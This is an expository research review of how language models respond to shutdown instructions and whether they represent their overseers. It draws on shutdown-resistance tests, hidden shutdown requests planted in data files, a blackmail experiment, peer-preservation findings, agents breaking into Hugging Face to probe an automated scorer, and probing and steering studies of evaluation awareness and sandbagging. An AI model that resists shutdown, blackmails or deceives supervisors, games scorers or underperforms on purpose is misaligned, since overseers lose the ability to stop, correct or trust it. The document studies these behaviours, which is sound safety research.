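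If an agent avoids a kind of interference that neither it nor its predecessors have met, past failures can't explain why. It may have been lucky, or its usual route may happen to avoid the overseer. Otherwise, it must have used something besides its record of rewards, such as a sign that the interference was coming, a rule built in by a designer, or knowledge from other sources about what people are likely to do.

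## Language models under shutdown instructions and tests

Unlike the learners in the last section, which started with no information about people, language models begin their training by predicting text that people wrote. Information about what managers want and how employees respond helps a model continue an email in which a manager cancels a project. The neuron for favourable reviews that Radford and colleagues found came from this kind of training.

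A large language model probably represents people in some detail before anyone tells it to shut down. If it then resists, an inspector may well find a representation of the person who gave the instruction, but the model would have had it anyway. The representation matters only if it causes the resistance, so that changing it would change what the model does.

### A shutdown notice in the middle of a task

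Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, began publishing the best-known shutdown tests in 2025. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes a later version by Schlatter and colleagues (2026). Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, they received a notice that running the command again would start a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

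The wording of the instructions made a large difference. When the experimenters told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when they added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task, but fell to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

To resist in this test, a language model needs only the information in the notice that asking for another problem starts the shutdown script. This information has the form of a third-grade model, because the shutdown depends on what the language model does. But it is about a script, and the language model can read it instead of working it out. A short program that disabled the script whenever the word "shutdown" appeared would resist just as well, without any information about who wanted the shutdown or why.

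### Ambiguous instructions

The effect of wording suggests that the models weren't reacting to the notice alone. Rajamanoharan and Nanda examined this in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, using similar maths problems and mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next task, letting the shutdown happen. Each rate in the table comes from 1,000 runs.

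| What the model was told | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

When the model didn't comply, it most often tried to save or submit its answers or to look at the shutdown script, and in some runs it tried to disable the script. This measure is stricter than Palisade's, which counted only successful sabotage. Under the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown either.

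Google DeepMind concluded that the instructions conflicted. The user had asked the model both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing, and the model had no clear way to rank the two requests. The threat of replacement didn't bring the resistance back, though it should have if the model had a strong drive to survive.

In 33% of the non-compliant runs without a warning, the model's written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. With the warning, this share rose to 89%. Per 1,000 runs, the warning therefore cut the non-compliant runs that lacked this reasoning from about 620 to about 18, but cut those that contained it only from about 310 to 140. So most of the remaining resistance came from runs in which the reasoning included speculation about what the person who set the puzzle might really want.

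That is a representation of the fourth grade, and its inaccuracy may have contributed to the resistance. A model that mistakes the notice for a puzzle may resist because it represents its overseer as approving. The short program in the earlier example would also resist, so resisting in the test doesn't require such a representation. Written reasoning is also an imperfect record of what caused an action.

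Palisade agrees that the models resist largely in order to finish the task, and says it never claimed they have a general drive to survive. The remaining disagreement is about how much can be concluded from the effect of clearer instructions. Palisade found that telling models to put shutdown above all other instructions didn't end resistance in every model. It also argues that one can nearly always find a prompt that removes a particular behaviour, but that it is harder to find one that produces a behaviour developers have trained against. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clearer prompts and found them less effective than its own, which it took as further evidence that behaviour in this environment depends on wording. But it didn't test Grok 4, the model that had resisted most persistently.

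A commenter on Google DeepMind's analysis thought that "ambiguity" missed the point. In the commenter's view, the model recognises that avoiding shutdown helps it achieve its goal, but gives this less weight than an explicit instruction. More capable systems would recognise that many other unwanted actions also help, and no prompt could list them all. A reply distinguished the narrow reasoning "shutdown would stop me from doing this task" from a general tendency towards self-preservation acquired in training. The narrow reasoning is enough to explain the results. The commenter answered that this reasoning was already the source of the concern, because a model that thought harder would apply it to more situations.

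The narrow version seems to explain these experiments better, though the commenter may still be right about future ones. Both accounts require the model to represent a fact about the task, that shutdown prevents success, but not the person who wants the shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* adds that the experiment covers a single task, that most of the persistent resistance came from one of the thirteen models, and that a model that kept running would have caused no harm.

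### Requests that an agent can check

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models by inserting shutdown requests into records of existing work sessions. They took 50 tasks or sessions each from SWE-bench Verified (programming tasks), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers working with coding agents). They replayed each record up to each of ten points, inserted each of six shutdown requests there, and recorded how seven models responded, for a total of 63,000 tests.

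The agent could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first ask for a check of the request's digital signature to confirm whether it came from a trusted operator. Postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task all counted as non-compliance. The overall non-compliance rate was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in every collection, while Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7% on Terminal-Bench.

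Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without a trusted operator or a signature check. In another set, they hid a request to stop inside a file or database result that the agent read while working. The agent was wrong to stop in these tests, because anyone able to edit the file could have written the request. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Non-compliance with the check | Non-compliance without it | Stops for hidden requests |
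|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Biyani and colleagues conclude that agents without a way to check a request's source trade one failure for the other. The comparison exaggerates this trade-off because the hidden request always used the same wording, in which a human overseer orders an emergency halt. When the agents received this wording as an ordinary request, without the check, they failed to comply only 3.1% of the time. When it was hidden in data, they stopped in 64 of 224 cases (29%). The seven models as a group therefore responded differently depending on where the words appeared.

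To produce this difference, a model needs some information about where the request came from, though perhaps not much. A rule such as "ignore commands inside data files" would be enough, and it requires no information about the sender. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in most cases of both kinds, so its results give little evidence of even that rule.

Non-compliance often required even less modeling of the overseer. In 77% of the non-compliant responses in the tests without the check, the agent continued the task, as it would have if it had never read the request. The wording that produced the most non-compliance was a warning that the agent had used 95% of its budget of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. After a similar warning, Kimi K3 wrote "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget", a response that involves a model of the budget limit rather than of a person.

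In the main Terminal-Bench tests, 39% of non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious, and most of these came from Qwen. An agent that suspects a forged request is considering that the sender may want to deceive it, which comes close to the fourth grade. Another 22% of non-compliant responses prioritized the task. A separate AI model assigned these labels from the agents' written responses, and Biyani and colleagues warn that the labels don't establish motives.

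Doubt about the sender and attachment to the task may be separate causes of resistance, since they follow different patterns. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's non-compliance fell from 21.6% for requests near the start of the record to 2.9% for those near the end, mostly because it expressed fewer suspicions. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's non-compliance rose from 1.6% to 6.1% between the same points, and agents more often wrote that they were nearly finished.

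Some agents did not comply even after the check had confirmed the operator's signature, when they had the information that the trusted operator wanted them to stop. On SWE-chat, these cases made up 61% of the non-compliant responses, or roughly 180 out of 21,000 responses. Most of the non-compliant responses in this collection formally postponed or refused the shutdown. Some of the postponements may have been mistakes, since 18.5% of the labelled responses agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

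These tests begin when the request arrives. An agent that had persuaded its operator never to send one would score as fully compliant.

### Pressure on a supervisor

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes an experiment, reported by Anthropic in 2025, that gave a model the chance to influence the person planning to shut it down. Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

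This plan does seem to need the fourth grade, because the threat is useful only if the supervisor wants to keep the affair secret and believes that the model could expose it. The model may have continued a familiar blackmail plot without working out what this supervisor wanted, but such plots depend on what people fear, and a model that can apply one to new emails has information about those fears. The experiment shows that a language model can use this information to resist, although the maths tests show that resistance doesn't always need it.

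The OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026) describes research from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz on models that protected other AI systems. Models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro used deception and manipulation to prevent the shutdown of these systems, without explicit instructions to do so. Since the shutdown threatened another system, self-preservation can't fully explain the behaviour. Soares's argument about deception suggests that whether the models had to represent anyone's beliefs depends on how they arrived at the deception.

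### An automated judge

The overseer can also be a program. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than at stealing answers. Many of the agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks, so they looked for other ways to pass.

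The agents expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and reject an answer reached by the wrong route. This expectation is a model of the overseer's behaviour, the third grade, because it predicts a verdict from the agent's actions. They also expected the judge to be a language model that would draw conclusions from the record. Predicting what such a judge will conclude comes close to the fourth grade, but requires little information about the judge's aims beyond the rule it applies.

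The agents' model of the judge was wrong. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented this check, and the agents could have passed with answers they already had. They didn't need to model the judge to get past it, but judging by their written reasoning, that model explains much of what they did. Looking only for what resistance requires would miss a case like this, in which a false and unnecessary representation of an overseer leads to harmful behaviour.

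A person is harder to model in this way than a scorer with a fixed rule, because she can change her standard or examine other evidence. In every case METR saw in which the agents reasoned about altering their records, their stated aim was to mislead the automated scorer, not humans. They showed no interest in altering their written reasoning, although a scorer with full access could have read it. METR's investigators later analysed about 1,300 of the records, including the reasoning.

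This suggests that the agents' model of the scorer didn't include the people who ran the test. But METR's evidence on this point comes from what the agents wrote, and they may have represented those people internally without mentioning them. Only a study of the agents' activations could reveal that.

### Decodable, usable and causal

A study of activations can support three claims about information on an overseer. The information is *decodable* if an experimenter can recover it from the activations, *usable* if it is in a form the rest of the network could draw on, and *causal* for some behaviour if changing it changes that behaviour.

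For example, a robot might store a photograph of the duty roster. A decoder that can read handwriting would recover the guard's name, Ana, from the photograph, but the robot can't use the name unless it has such a decoder itself. If the robot stores the name as text, its route planner could use it. One can test whether it does by replacing "Ana" with "Carl" in the text and checking whether the robot's route changes.

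Li and colleagues require a probe to be simple, which helps to separate information the network can use from information that is merely decodable. A later layer can easily compute a linear function of the activations, so it could use whatever a linear probe finds. They also require that an equally simple function can't find the same thing in the input. This condition is harder to meet than it may seem. They point out that simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of gender and of which capital belongs to which country.

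Li and colleagues also limit their definition to the current state of the world and leave the effects of actions to future work. A network could therefore have a world model in their sense that includes "an evaluator is present" but has no information about what the evaluator will do, which would be weaker than a third-grade model.

To test the causal claim, experimenters usually add a chosen direction to the network's activations, a method called *steering*, and see whether the output changes. Richens and colleagues warn that such tests may presuppose what they are meant to establish, because the experimenter decides in advance what to look for and where. If the output changes, the direction can influence the behaviour, but the network may make little use of it without steering.

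### Reading a test from the activations

Most of the internal evidence concerns *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. This involves information about whether an observer is present, which an AI would also need in order to model that observer. Evaluation awareness matters for the results above because a model that recognises a shutdown test may behave differently in the test than in ordinary use.

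Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. Once the transcripts included a shutdown request, those based on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench averaged 0.95 and 0.98, while those based on real developer sessions averaged 0.79. Transcripts of genuine use scored 0.81. The developer sessions therefore look fairly natural to an outside reader, but these scores don't show whether the tested models recognised that they were being tested.

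Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked inside six open-weight models, meaning models whose internal parameters are public. They wrote each of 16 prompts in two versions, for example with "You are talking to a real user" in one and "You are talking to an AI evaluator" in the other. At each layer they then computed the average difference

v = (1/16) Σᵢ [a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻)],

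where a(x) is the list of activations at the end of prompt x, xᵢ⁺ is the version about ordinary use and xᵢ⁻ is the version about a test. A new prompt scores high if its activations lie far along v, which suggests ordinary use, and low if they suggest a test.

They applied this score to real user requests and to prompts from an honesty benchmark. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a random user request scores higher than a random benchmark prompt. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Every model exceeded 0.7 at its best layer, though some layers fell below chance.

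Olmo3's developers released versions of both its models from several stages of training. The base versions, trained only to predict text, already separated the two kinds of prompt, and training on example answers made the separation clearer. This supports the idea that text prediction alone gives a model some information about who is addressing it.

The models' written responses were a poor guide to this information. Heidari and colleagues had another model rate three responses to each of 1,000 benchmark prompts for signs of test awareness, on a scale from 0 to 3. At least 93.9% of each model's responses scored 0. The correlation between these ratings and the internal scores was below 0.19 in every model, and the two measures shared less than 0.06 bits of information. Most random directions predicted the ratings about as well. Since nearly all the ratings were 0, there was little variation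 for any score to predict.

Measurements of what models write also depend on which text the experimenter reads. In *Value Leakage* (2026), 5.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning records showed clear evaluation awareness, but 2.6% of the summarised records did. According to Heidari and colleagues, one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

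The internal scores have their own weakness, because they depend on how the experimenter words the prompts. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of describing ordinary use, which gave 36 directions for each model. Larger Qwen2.5 models tended to separate the prompts better with one combination (a correlation of +0.94 between separation and the logarithm of model size) and worse with another (−0.82). Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in separation.

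Directions that Noël built with the same wording but different tasks were almost identical, while those he built with different wordings were about 68° apart on average. A model may therefore have many evaluation-awareness directions rather than one, each tied to a way of describing a test.

Noël also found that the two classes of prompt in a widely used dataset can largely be distinguished by their form. The test prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while the others are real requests from users. A direction he constructed to contain no information about evaluation still reproduced a substantial part of each published score. This problem is the reason for Li and colleagues' condition about the input. Noël criticizes the measurement but doesn't deny that models represent being tested. Heidari and colleagues reduced the problem by matching the style of their 16 pairs, but the prompts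 they used to test the result still differed in topic, style and length.

### Changing the representation

Heidari and colleagues also steered four of their models towards the "test" end of the direction. The models then wrote more often about being tested. The average rating rose by about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. The effect was irregular in Qwen3-32B, where many settings produced empty responses. Steering the other way had little effect, because the models hardly mentioned tests to begin with.

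This result illustrates the warning about interventional tests, because the direction can cause a model to write about tests but barely predicts when the model does so under normal conditions. The experiment measured only what the models wrote about being tested, not whether they became more honest, more obedient or less willing to accept shutdown.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) examined deliberate underperformance. Llama-3.3-70B correctly answered 58.6% of a set of questions about hazardous knowledge, and 15.6% when its prompt told it to underperform. The best of six probes for evaluation awareness had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.58 for prompt length alone on the same data.

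Steering with the probes recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, leaving the model with fewer than 18% of its answers correct. Adding a sentence to the prompt suggesting that the model was in real use recovered 83% of the loss, bringing accuracy back to about 51%. The behaviour therefore depended on what the prompt said about the model's situation. Steering along the direction the probe had found hardly changed that behaviour, so a probe that decodes well doesn't guarantee a way to control what the model does.

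Nguyen and colleagues also steered the model with features, which are components of its activations that a separate network extracts and researchers label by apparent meaning. The best feature recovered about 25% of the lost accuracy, but an unrelated control feature, labelled as Japanese emoticons and cutesy expressions, recovered 22%. Without this control, the partial recovery might have looked like proof that the model underperformed because it was aware of the test.

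Other findings on whether evaluation awareness changes behaviour are mixed. Heidari and colleagues cite Hua and colleagues (2025), who made a model behave more as it does in ordinary use by intervening on its activations. Heidari and colleagues also list a 2026 paper in which Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff report only a limited effect, and one in which Deckenbach and colleagues report that models with information about how evaluations are designed get safer scores.

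### The missing experiment

None of these studies removed a representation of an overseer and then measured resistance. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) comes closest by steering a small model's answers about shutdown. The model read short scenarios and chose between STOP, which accepted a shutdown, and KEEP, which left the process running. Davaripour calculated which change to the activations would most increase the preference for KEEP over STOP, averaged that change over 24 training scenarios, and steered the model in the opposite direction.

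A classifier first decided whether a scenario concerned shutdown, and it detected 75% of those that did. If the model preferred KEEP, the procedure tried five steering strengths and used the weakest that changed the answer to STOP without disrupting the output. The procedure changed the answer in 2 of 96 new shutdown scenarios, each time in only one of the two possible orders of the options. Both scenarios concerned the model's own shutdown. The procedure changed no decisions in the control scenarios.

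Davaripour defined the direction by the answer it favours, so it may not represent the operator. Even a large effect would have shown only that one can push a model towards STOP. To test whether a representation of the overseer drives resistance, an experimenter would have to identify that representation independently of the answer, for example by varying who sends the same request. Noël's results suggest doing this with many wordings, and the emoticon feature shows the need for unrelated controls.

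The experimenter would then remove the representation and repeat a test such as that of Biyani and colleagues. If resistance stayed the same, and no copy of the information remained elsewhere in the network, the resistance in that test would not depend on that information. A fall in resistance would be harder to interpret, because the removal might have left the model unable to understand the request or carry out the task it was protecting.

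Resistance could also rise, because an agent that can no longer represent who is asking it to stop may have less reason to comply. When Biyani and colleagues gave agents a trusted operator and a way to check her signature, non-compliance on Terminal-Bench fell in six of the seven models. Without the check, the request that mentioned a human overseer produced the least non-compliance of the six tested.
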